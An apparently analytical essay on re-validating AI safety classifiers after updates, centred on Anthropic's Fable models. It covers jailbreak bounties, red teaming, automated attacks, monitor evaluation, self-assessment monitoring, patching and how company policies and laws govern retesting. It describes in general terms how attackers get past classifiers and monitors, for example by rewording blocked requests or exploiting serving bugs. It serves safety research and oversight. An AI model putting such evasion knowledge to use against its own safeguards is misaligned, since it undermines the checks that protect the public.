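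Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research, so the definition of what is forbidden seems broadly the same as in 5.1. Most of the reduction would then come from a better classifier or a smaller margin. A better classifier is entirely possible, since Anthropic had five months of real traffic to learn from, but either change could produce the same percentages.

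Meanwhile, the model behind the safeguards had become more capable. The Mythos version's score on Anthropic's test of rediscovering known software vulnerabilities rose from 78.3% to 89.6%, according to the product page for *Claude Fable 5.2*. Fable 5.2's safeguards would therefore need a lower miss rate than Fable 5.1's to keep the danger the same.

Anthropic says that the safeguards of Fable 5.2 are as robust as those of 5.1, which it earlier called comparable to those of Fable 5. Even if each comparison is fair, a series of them can miss a gradual decline. If three successive updates each raised the attack success rate by 20%, a small test might miss each increase, but the final rate would be 73% higher than the first. Testing the newest version against the June launch version, under the same rules and definition of harm, would make a decline of that size easier to detect.

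## How a changed safeguard can be validated again

Anthropic changed the classifiers on its Fable models at least four times between July and November 2026. No developer can run a two-month bounty after every change, so developers need tests that suit the change, and they need to know what passing each one does not show. The least demanding tests take an hour or two of computing, while the strongest need hundreds of skilled people.

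### Old attacks and fresh synthetic ones

A regression suite is a stored collection of known attacks that the developer reruns after each change. It finds old vulnerabilities that have returned if the developer compares the results attack by attack, since the total number of blocked attacks can stay the same even when some that used to fail now succeed. Passing the suite is weak evidence that the system resists new attacks, because people designed the stored ones against an earlier system.

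Fresh synthetic attacks cover a wider range, and software can generate thousands of them. But engineers may overfit a classifier, tuning it to do well on a particular test. Drawing on their experience of running classifiers in production, Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying only on synthetic benchmarks can lead to "overfitting on limited test cases". This can happen unintentionally. Suppose engineers train 20 candidate classifiers that all have a true miss rate of 2%, with unrelated mistakes, and test each on the same 1,000 attacks. By chance alone, the best will appear to miss only about 1.2%. If the engineers choose that one and publish its score, they report an improvement that doesn't exist.

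The developer can guard against this by keeping a second set of attacks out of both training and selection, and using it once, at the end. If the engineers then change the classifier in response to the result, they need a new set.

A fresh set of attacks can still mislead if they all come from one generator. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) tested this on a monitor that watches AI agents for harmful actions. The monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them. Using several generators and reporting the worst result helps, but AISI says that showing synthetic attacks resemble real ones is an unsolved problem.

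### Testing the route to the customer

Customers reach a classifier through serving software, which has its own faults. Cunningham and colleagues found that "infrastructure bugs can create effective jailbreaks", and they recommend end-to-end tests, which send requests through the whole product as a customer would.

The prototype's 128-token leak was a fault of this kind, and the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's contractor chats was a much larger one. According to The Next Web, a setting meant only for internal use turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic on platforms that about 50,000 people could use. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the chats for harmful biology. It flagged 1,197 chats as high risk, all but 62 of which came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red teaming. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Still, Anthropic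 concluded that other gaps it didn't know about had become more likely.

A very simple test would have caught this one. The developer sends a request that the classifier always blocks, then checks that the user gets no output and that the log records the attempt. Anthropic said in its 2025 safeguards report that it continually tests whether safeguards perform consistently across its products. But end-to-end tests only cover the routes that someone has thought to list, and in its first risk report, in February 2026, Anthropic did not treat the contractor platforms as a source of risk.

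The 2025 safeguards report lists possible responses to future problems, including treating jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures as real vulnerabilities, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to doing so. That rule would be stricter than the one Anthropic applied to the prototype, when it left the leak out of the result.

### Shadow deployment

A shadow deployment is the best way to measure a safeguard's refusal rate and compute use, because ordinary users supply the traffic that the safeguard will face, and enough of it. To measure a refusal rate of 0.05% to within a tenth of its value, a developer needs about 770,000 exchanges, which a service with a million requests a day collects in less than a day.

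Running the new version in shadow mode, without letting it block anything, can't measure how well it resists attacks. Few users in the traffic are attackers, and those few never see a block from the new version, so they have no reason to change their approach. If the shadow version flags less than the old one, it may be more accurate or merely more permissive.

For some kinds of harm, a developer can tell whether a safeguard that flags less is raising fewer false alarms or missing more real harm. OpenAI's new classifier for child sexual abuse images found about as many abusive uploads as the old one with 48% fewer flags, so each flag was about twice as likely to be right (1 / 0.52 ≈ 1.9). In a partner's test, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, Newsroom America reports. The classifier's model card covers offline tests, tests on live uploads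 and partner tests in separate sections (OpenAI, 2026), which makes it easier to see what each contributed. An average over all uploads can still hide a weak spot, such as the low detection for images of Black children that Rodriguez and colleagues found, so the comparison should cover each group separately.

The method works for these images because reviewers can recognise them on sight and the uploads contain enough of them to count. Requests for help with weapons are far rarer, and the successful ones are often disguised.

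### People attacking the release candidate

To test the safeguard's resistance, the developer needs people who can adapt their attacks. They should attack the exact release candidate, with the classifier, threshold, protected model, serving software and any fallback model that customers will get. The result then applies directly to the product, so nobody has to argue that it transfers from a similar system. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that human red teaming must continue at regular intervals alongside automated tests. They also found that giving testers sample questions with the grading criteria made the work more efficient, because testers learned what counted as a worrying answer.

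When engineers fix the holes that testers find, the version that ships is again one that nobody has attacked. A developer can reduce this problem by saving part of the testers' time for the repaired version.

### A standing bounty

A standing bounty stays open while the live system runs. At the launch of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 per universal jailbreak. It estimated that a skilled person who needed 50 hours to find one would earn $520 an hour at the top rate. For Fable 5, it opened a HackerOne programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks.

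The attackers face the real product, and each update comes under attack without any new arrangements. But an update that is live only briefly gets little testing. Suppose 100 people each spend 13 hours a month, the average pace in the prototype's bounty. A version that lasts six weeks gets about 2,000 hours of attack, somewhat more than the 2026 production system got in its test. A version that lasts a week gets about 300. Unless the developer records which version each report concerns, the total will make every version look better tested than it was. Customers, including malicious ones, also have access during the test.

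A bounty can also test the monitoring. The developer knows which accounts belong to successful attackers, so it can check how many of those accounts its monitoring flags. Anthropic planned to use its bounty this way in 2025.

Severity grades in bounty results can change over several months even if the safeguard does not. Anthropic's published draft scale for cyber jailbreaks measures what an attacker gains beyond the tools already available. In one of its examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. This would have counted as serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but it scores zero today because every scanner detects it. A falling count of severe jailbreaks may therefore reflect better scanning tools rather than a stronger safeguard. To compare two versions of a safeguard, the developer should grade both sets of findings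 against the tools available on the same date.

### Monitoring after launch

Monitoring can find attacks that no tester thought of. It can also spend more time on each conversation than a live classifier, because nobody is waiting for an answer.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude then states whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. This takes little computing because the model still holds the processed conversation in memory. On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority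 ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

These percentages compare one classifier with another. If the stronger one recognises only 80% of real misuse, then 78% of its flags amounts to 62% of the misuse, plus any that only self-assessment catches. The result leaves out conversations that both classifiers miss. A false-positive rate of 1% would also be too high for blocking. It produces 10,000 flags per million harmless conversations, so reviewers need the priority scores to decide where to start.

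When used to block requests live, self-assessment lowered the attack success rate only from 79% to 54%, according to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Attackers who can see that a request was blocked can keep rewording it until it gets through. Anthropic therefore runs self-assessment where users can't see it and groups each day's flags by customer, which can expose someone who spreads misuse over many requests. In one case, this revealed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

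The protected model is also the monitor here, so a new model brings a new monitor, often a better one. 凤凰网 reports that the smallest of four models caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, both at a 1% false-positive rate. But the developer has to measure the monitor again for each new model, and a disguise that works on the model while it answers might also work when it reviews the exchange.

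Monitoring also depends on having conversations to review. Some business customers have contracts under which Anthropic keeps none of their conversations. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system for flagging misuse by these customers while the data stays in their own cloud. It entered public testing in November. In the contractor chats, the faulty setting had switched off logging, so monitoring could not have found the gap.

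### Which change needs which test

Every change needs an end-to-end check and a shadow deployment, because both take few resources and any update can break the serving software or alter refusals. Which other tests are needed depends on what changed.

| Change | What still holds from earlier tests | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold only | Every known break still works | Count stored attacks that score between the two thresholds, then have people attack the new setting |
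| Retraining | The method can work, but no individual result is certain | Regression suite, attack by attack; fresh synthetic attacks; people attacking old and new versions side by side |
| New design | Results for any component that stays the same, when tested alone | All the tests for retraining, plus attacks aimed at the first stage, and long inputs and tool use |
| New protected model | An unchanged input classifier blocks the same requests | Refit probes and reset thresholds; rerun attacks with the new model writing the answers; measure how useful those answers are; new human red teaming |
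| New subject area | Very little | New questions and grading from experts, harmless traffic from that field, and new human red teaming |

A lower threshold with no other change can only block more, so the developer just has to measure the extra refusals.

The amount of testing should also depend on how much the change could matter. Moving a threshold slightly doesn't justify a new bounty if few stored attacks score near it. Switching to a protected model that is much better at biology probably does justify one, even if the classifier stays the same.

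### The price of certainty

Anthropic's 2026 production system had one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries, or 0.005 per thousand. Suppose a later version is twice as easy to break. Let λ₀ be the old rate and λ₁ the new one, both per thousand queries. The number of queries needed to detect the difference, in thousands, is roughly

(1.96 × √λ₀ + 0.84 × √λ₁)² / (λ₁ − λ₀)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% power). With rates of 0.005 and 0.010, the formula gives about two million queries, ten times the number people sent to the production system.

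| Increase the test should detect | Queries needed | Breaks expected with no change | Breaks expected with the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| By half | 7.2 million | 36 | 54 |
| Double | 2.0 million | 10 | 20 |
| Triple | 0.6 million | 3 | 9 |
| Fivefold | 0.2 million | 1 | 5 |

Repeating the 198,000-query test would therefore probably detect only an increase of about fivefold or more. At that test's pace, two million queries would take about 17,000 hours. If each person worked 26 hours, as in the prototype's bounty, the developer would need about 670 people. Anthropic has been releasing a new Fable every two or three months.

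Even this is optimistic, because it treats the old rate as known when it comes from a single break. If the developer has to measure both versions, detecting a doubling takes about 70 breaks, which means roughly 4.5 million queries on each version.

So if the developer counts only serious breaks, no realistic amount of red teaming can show that a good safeguard is exactly as robust as the one before it.

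### Getting more from the same attackers

One way to save effort is to have the same attackers try the same questions on both versions. Some attackers are much better than others and some questions are much easier, and in separate tests these differences can hide the difference between the safeguards. They largely cancel out when both versions are tested with the same attackers and questions.

For example, suppose attackers get a useful answer on 20% of their attempts against the old version and 30% against the new one. If a separate group of attackers tests each version, the developer needs about 290 attempts per version to detect the difference, or 580 in total. Now suppose each attacker tries each question on both versions, and that 16% of these pairs of attempts succeed on both versions, 14% only on the new one and 4% only on the old one. About 140 pairs are enough, or 280 attempts in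 total.

Attackers learn as they go, so half of them should start with each version, and they shouldn't know which is which. The developer also has to keep the old system, including its protected model, in working order to be able to run the comparison a year later.

A test also needs a pass mark that is hard to meet with weak evidence. If a safeguard passes whenever the developer finds no significant difference, a small test is the easiest to pass. Medical researchers avoid this with a non-inferiority margin. Before the trial, they set the largest loss of effectiveness they would accept from a new drug, and the drug passes only if the data rule out a larger loss. A small trial usually fails because its results are too imprecise to do so.

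Suppose this test were applied to Anthropic's published counts, with a doubling of the break rate as the margin. With 95% confidence, the production system's rate is at most 1.5 times that of the older two-classifier system, so it passes. Against the first cascade, the upper limit is about four times the cascade's rate, so the production system fails, even though its measured rate was lower than the cascade's. These calculations treat the breaks as independent and ignore the changes in bounty rules and protected models. Anthropic also set no margin beforehand, and a result is much weaker evidence when the margin is chosen after seeing the data.

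Rare breaks are hard to count even with a margin. If two versions are equally hard to break, it takes about 50 breaks to show that the new one is less than twice as easy to break as the old one, and about 20 to show that it is less than three times as easy.

The larger saving comes from counting individual answers, which attackers obtain far more often than universal jailbreaks. Let d be the share of pairs in which an attacker succeeds on only one of the two versions, and m the margin. If the versions are equally good, the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of passing is about

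(1.645 + 0.84)² × d / m².

With d at 10% and m at five percentage points, this comes to about 250 pairs, or 31 people each trying eight questions on both versions. Results from the same person tend to be similar, so the real number is higher. At a correlation of 0.3, it would be about 96 people, which is still manageable.

A five-point margin may be too large for a developer worried about long weapons projects. In the chain-of-steps model with 50 steps, five more points of fully detailed answers make success about 3.4 to 4.2 times as likely. Halving the margin would quadruple the number of pairs needed. The test can also miss a universal jailbreak that only one attacker in a hundred would find, because that person's eight answers barely change the average, so the developer still needs a bounty for such jailbreaks.

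Automated attackers cost even less. A developer can run them with exactly the same effort against both versions and repeat the comparison after every update, as Anthropic did for Fable 5 and 5.1. AISI's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers used about 660,000 queries, a third of the two million in the sample-size example. But those queries all came from one method, so they can't replace 660,000 queries from people with different ideas. If the same attacker needs 660,000 queries to break the old version and only 60,000 to break the new one, the developer has a clear warning. Even if the number doesn't change, the new version may still be weak against a method that the software doesn't try.

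### Patching as a partial substitute

A developer could also accept that testing will miss some vulnerabilities and concentrate on fixing them quickly. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well this can work. They took one successful example of each of six known kinds of jailbreak and had a language model write about 1,000 variations on each kind. They then used these variations to retrain a classifier that screens requests.

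The attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 on further attacks of the same kinds, and by a factor of more than 15 on altered versions that the classifier had not seen. The researchers reset the threshold to keep the original refusal rate, and refusals of ordinary requests rose only slightly, so most of the gain came from recognising the attacks better. Generating more variations helped a great deal, and using a more capable model to write them helped modestly.

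This test also used fixed attacks. The researchers chose beforehand how to alter the jailbreaks, and nobody studied the patched classifier to find a way around it. Anthropic's own trial of patching, which used prompts from the prototype's bounty, has the same weakness. There is good evidence that a patch stops close copies of a known attack, but less evidence that it stops the person who invented the attack.

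Patching also works only if the developer notices the jailbreak. Suppose that after each repair it takes g days for the next public jailbreak to appear, then n days for the developer to notice it and r days to fix it. The share of time during which a jailbreak is available is

(n + r) / (g + n + r).

If each new jailbreak appears 50 days after the last fix, and takes two days to notice and five to fix, a working jailbreak is available 12% of the time. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on 10–20% of days, or less. Some fixes require a new design, as one of Anthropic's did. If a fix takes six weeks, that 12% rises to 47%. If the finder keeps a jailbreak private, the developer may never notice it, so a fast repair process won't help.

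Patching the safeguard also means retraining it, which carries the same risks. At a minimum, the developer should rerun the regression suite and check refusals before the patch goes live, then leave the bounty open to test the patched safeguard.

How much protection patching provides depends on how quickly an attacker can get the answers they need. Anthropic assumes that a novice needs dozens of answers over weeks or months to build a weapon, and a repair within ten days would interrupt such a project. But someone who can collect a complete plan in one afternoon would have it before the developer had read the first report of the problem. Anthropic admits in its safeguards report that it doesn't know how likely that is.

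## Who must retest, and when

Suppose a developer raises the threshold on its biology classifier to reduce refusals and changes nothing else. The new version can't be more robust than the old one and may be less robust. Whether anyone has to test it again depends on the developer's own policy and, in some places, on the law.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy on catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach in May. Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. In the EU, companies can sign a code of practice on how to meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train frontier models.

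| Rules | What triggers a new assessment | Who decides | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The calendar (every three to six months), or a significantly more capable model | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A Risk Report, with redactions |
| OpenAI | A new frontier model, or a change that makes the existing report on safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable" | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | Information about safeguards at major launches, sometimes redacted |
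| Google DeepMind | A model that reaches a critical capability level, with further reviews after release | Internal governance bodies | Reports that accompany major models |
| EU code | Anything that materially undermines the reasons for accepting the risk | The developer, which answers to the EU's AI Office | A summary, if others need it to assess or reduce the risk |
| California | A new or "substantially modified" frontier model | The developer | A transparency report |

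None of the five explicitly lists a threshold change as a trigger, but a developer could read some of them as covering one.

### Anthropic's promise of equal robustness

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it promised to reassess its whole argument for the safeguards at least once a year. It also listed seven things to watch between reassessments, such as jailbreaks becoming public or the bounty paying too little. If a change could materially weaken the argument, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. The officer would also review the list before Anthropic released a novel model, put a model into a new kind of product or offered a new form of access, such as fine-tuning.

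One item on the list, "Persistent Changes in Our Safeguards", describes a check of whether each product still has classifiers, access controls, monitoring and a way to respond quickly. A product would still pass this check if a higher threshold made its classifier looser, although the item's name suggests that it covers such a change.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and had amended it four times by July. The company now promises to keep classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers" against chemical and biological weapons. Because the baseline is fixed, the rule avoids the gradual decline that comparing each version only with the last can miss. Raising a classifier's threshold would break the promise if it made the classifier weaker than the baseline.

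The baseline is not entirely clear, but "initial" probably means the classifiers launched with Opus 4, not the 2024 prototype, because the policy links to the announcement of that model's safeguards. Those safeguards addressed several kinds of weapon, but Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) notes that the classifiers covered only biological weapons at first. The policy also doesn't specify how to measure robustness. Two systems can rank differently on breaks per query, hours to a universal jailbreak and success rates on stored attacks, so Anthropic could keep the promise by one measure and break it by another.

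The promise also does not cover cybersecurity. Anthropic sets capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, but not for cyberattacks. It could therefore cut Fable's cyber blocks in September and November without the promise applying.

For the subjects it does cover, Anthropic must either keep its practices in line with its latest Risk Report or disclose noteworthy changes, usually in the next report. It should also make a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. A Risk Report covers events up to a date at most 30 days before publication, and the next one can follow six months later. A change made just after that date could therefore go unreported for about seven months.

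This has already mattered for the August update that loosened Fable's biology classifier. According to the blogger thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August 2026 report covered events up to 15 July, so it didn't have to cover that update. Under the policy, Anthropic can wait until about February 2027 to report on it, and by then it will have released at least two newer versions of Fable.

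The reports can still reveal facts that outsiders would otherwise never learn. The August report disclosed that Anthropic's biology classifiers were off for contractors for eleven months, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic downgraded its February verdict as a result. In 2025, Anthropic had written that it would treat any period with its output classifiers down as somewhat worse than one with a universal jailbreak available, and that it expected such periods to be rare.

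Two of the people who run Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, make the final decision on a Risk Report. They then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee Anthropic's mission. The board and the Trust have to approve the report only if Anthropic's case relies heavily on its risks being small compared with those from other developers. An outside review is required only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that can automate AI research. The Trust can also ask for one, but thezvi notes that it hadn't done so for the August report. About once a year, outsiders check whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

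### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under OpenAI's framework, the higher threshold would need a new assessment if it counted as a significant change in how the company deploys the model. OpenAI's examples are much bigger changes: letting customers fine-tune a model, releasing its weights or adding significant new features. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases about whether the framework covers a model. It can't block a launch, because leadership can decide without it, but a board committee can review leadership's decision and the board can reverse it.

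OpenAI expects most launches to need few new safeguards and little new stress-testing, because it can reuse safeguards from earlier launches. This is sensible when the safeguard is the same, but the framework gives no test for when a new threshold or a more capable model means reuse is no longer justified.

Under its framework, OpenAI chooses how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and sets a minimum result the safeguard must reach. If the company repeated that measurement every time it changed a safeguard's threshold, it would know whether the looser version still passed. The framework doesn't require it to publish the minimum or the result, so outsiders couldn't check.

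OpenAI's rules let it lower its own requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but only if it publicly acknowledges doing so, judges that the overall risk won't meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the competitor. A developer that loosens a classifier because customers are complaining has no such duty to disclose the change, though the effect on an attacker may be the same.

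Google DeepMind requires a safety case for a model that reaches one of its critical capability levels. A governance body must find the case adequate before general release, and the company updates the case afterwards as its red teaming and understanding of the threats change. In principle, this process should catch a loosened classifier, but only if someone at the company decides that the change affects the case.

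### What the law adds

The EU code comes closest to requiring a new assessment in the threshold example. A developer that signs it must give the AI Office a model report explaining why the risks are acceptable, and must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification no longer holds. The code's examples include serious incidents, changed uses, and changes in a model's capabilities through further training or new tools. A developer that deliberately makes such a change must finish the new assessment before the changed model reaches the market. It must also review the reports for its most capable models at least every six months. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes OpenAI's commitment to do this.

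The examples don't include a higher threshold, but they aren't a complete list. Suppose the developer justified the risk by citing a classifier that blocks nearly all attacks. That justification is clearly weaker if the new setting blocks far fewer, but if it blocks only slightly fewer, the developer can argue that the change isn't material. A developer that never tests the new setting has little basis for deciding that no update is due.

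The code also lets a developer skip some duties, such as evaluation by outsiders, for a model it can treat as "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The developer must foresee no materially different ways for the risk to arise and know of no difference that could foreseeably increase it, and the new model must score at most negligibly higher on relevant capability tests. Differences in safety mitigations count, so a developer that knows its new classifier is looser can't rely on equal capability scores alone. Of the five sets of rules, only the code directly specifies when an old result stops being usable.

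California leaves more to the developer. Under SB 53, a company must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must explain in a published framework how they decide whether a modification is substantial. The phrase refers to the model, and a classifier's threshold isn't usually considered part of the model, so a developer could reasonably conclude that changing the threshold requires no report.

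Two other parts of the law may matter more. Large developers must follow their own published frameworks and can't make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company that kept advertising a strict classifier's red-teaming result after replacing that classifier with a much weaker one might break the second rule. How far the first rule applies depends on what the company puts in its framework. Anthropic handles requirements that differ from its voluntary policy in separate compliance documents, so California might not be able to enforce Anthropic's promise of equal robustness.

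### Where old evidence enters a safety case

Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a written argument that starts with a broad claim such as "this product won't make it much easier for a novice to build a biological weapon". The developer breaks this claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. When something changes, a reader can trace which claims have lost their support.

The May 2025 safeguards report for Opus 4 works much like this. Its central claim is that highly effective public jailbreaks will rarely be available. Anthropic gives five reasons, and raising the threshold would affect them differently.

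| Reason | Effect of raising only the threshold |
|---|---|
| Such jailbreaks are hard to find | Weaker, and the old red-teaming results no longer measure by how much |
| Few people have a reason to look for them | Stronger, because the classifier frustrates fewer honest users |
| Anthropic would notice one | Mostly unchanged |
| Anthropic could fix it quickly | Mostly unchanged |
| Repeated fixes make the system more robust over time | Unchanged, unless engineers raise the threshold again after each fix |

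The second reason is that a strict safeguard gives more people a motive to look for jailbreaks. Anthropic argued that few people would bother to look for them because the classifiers blocked only a few subjects and legitimate users could apply for an exemption. That was much less true of Fable 5 at launch, when almost any biology student had a motive. Security is therefore part of the case for loosening a strict safeguard, because a jailbreak someone develops to do homework may also work for other purposes.

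The first reason applies to evidence from people's attacks on earlier versions. Even the bounty Anthropic ran just before launch didn't test the exact system customers got. Testers attacked the new classifiers on Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Anthropic moved the bounty to Opus 4 only at launch. Anthropic also pointed out that few language models had classifiers in 2025 and that attackers would probably learn to deal with them, so an old result can become less reliable even if the developer changes nothing.

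The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues expresses old evidence as the time an attacker needs to evade the safeguards. Their hypothetical attacker needed 35 days, including 25 for jailbreaking. If a looser threshold halves the jailbreaking time, the total falls to 22.5 days. If half of the remaining attackers give up every ten days, about 9% would have lasted long enough before the change and 21% after it, so 2.4 times as many people would get all their answers. The developer would have to measure the jailbreaking time again, but could keep the estimates of how many people try and how long they persist.

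The developer needs to set a limit in advance to know whether 2.4 times is too many. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advises developers to plan their post-launch assessments before launch, including how often to run them and what would trigger an extra one. Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly required the company to specify what evidence would show that the system was within the accepted range of risk. But Anthropic found it difficult to set a precise target and interpreted the standard as "significant obstacles" on the most likely paths to harm. The closest it came to a limit was expecting public jailbreaks to be available on no more than 10–20% of days. A loosened classifier could become much weaker before anyone noticed that jailbreaks were available more often than that.

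### Should developers retest every update?

The argument against a full retest is that it would delay repairs. In the earlier patching example, a working jailbreak was available 12% of the time. Adding a two-month bounty before each fix would raise that to 57%, and the delay would do far more harm than the occasional bad patch.

A strict retesting rule could also discourage strict launches. If Anthropic had needed months of testing each time it loosened Fable 5's classifier, it would have had a reason to delay the model or start with a looser classifier. thezvi makes the same point about companies' risk policies, arguing that companies can't reasonably adopt strict rules if they can never relax them. But he also thinks companies should need much better reasons than they do now to relax their rules, especially when a release depends on the outcome.

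A company that deploys a classifier gains customers from fewer refusals, and it also chooses the tests and decides whether a change is big enough to need any. If it adjusts the classifier's threshold without telling anyone, customers, governments and researchers will keep relying on a test result for a system that is no longer in use, and they won't know to ask for a new test.

One compromise is to let developers tighten a safeguard immediately but require evidence before they loosen it. This works well when only the threshold changes, but less well for retraining, because a patch may reintroduce an old vulnerability. Developers could still ship an urgent patch first and test it within days. A change made to reduce refusals can wait for its test results, because nobody is endangered if a student gets a weaker model's answer for another week.

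Testing before each loosening is also becoming easier. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic aimed to build a method that finds jailbreaks of its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. In October 2026 it considered this goal met, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it ran on its biology classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. The bounty results may come from more than one version of the classifier, since Anthropic updated Fable's biology classifier in August. People may also still find attacks that the automated system misses. But if the system is nearly as good as Anthropic believes, a two-month delay no longer justifies shipping a looser classifier without attacking it first.

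A developer could publish a dated list of changes without delaying anything. Each entry could give the version, its refusal rate and the tests the developer ran on that exact version. Anthropic already announces when it loosens a safeguard, because customers want to know, and attackers can read those announcements too. So the main objection to the list, that it would tell attackers when a safeguard had become weaker, already applies to the announcements. Adding the results of attacks on the new version would mainly help people other than attackers.
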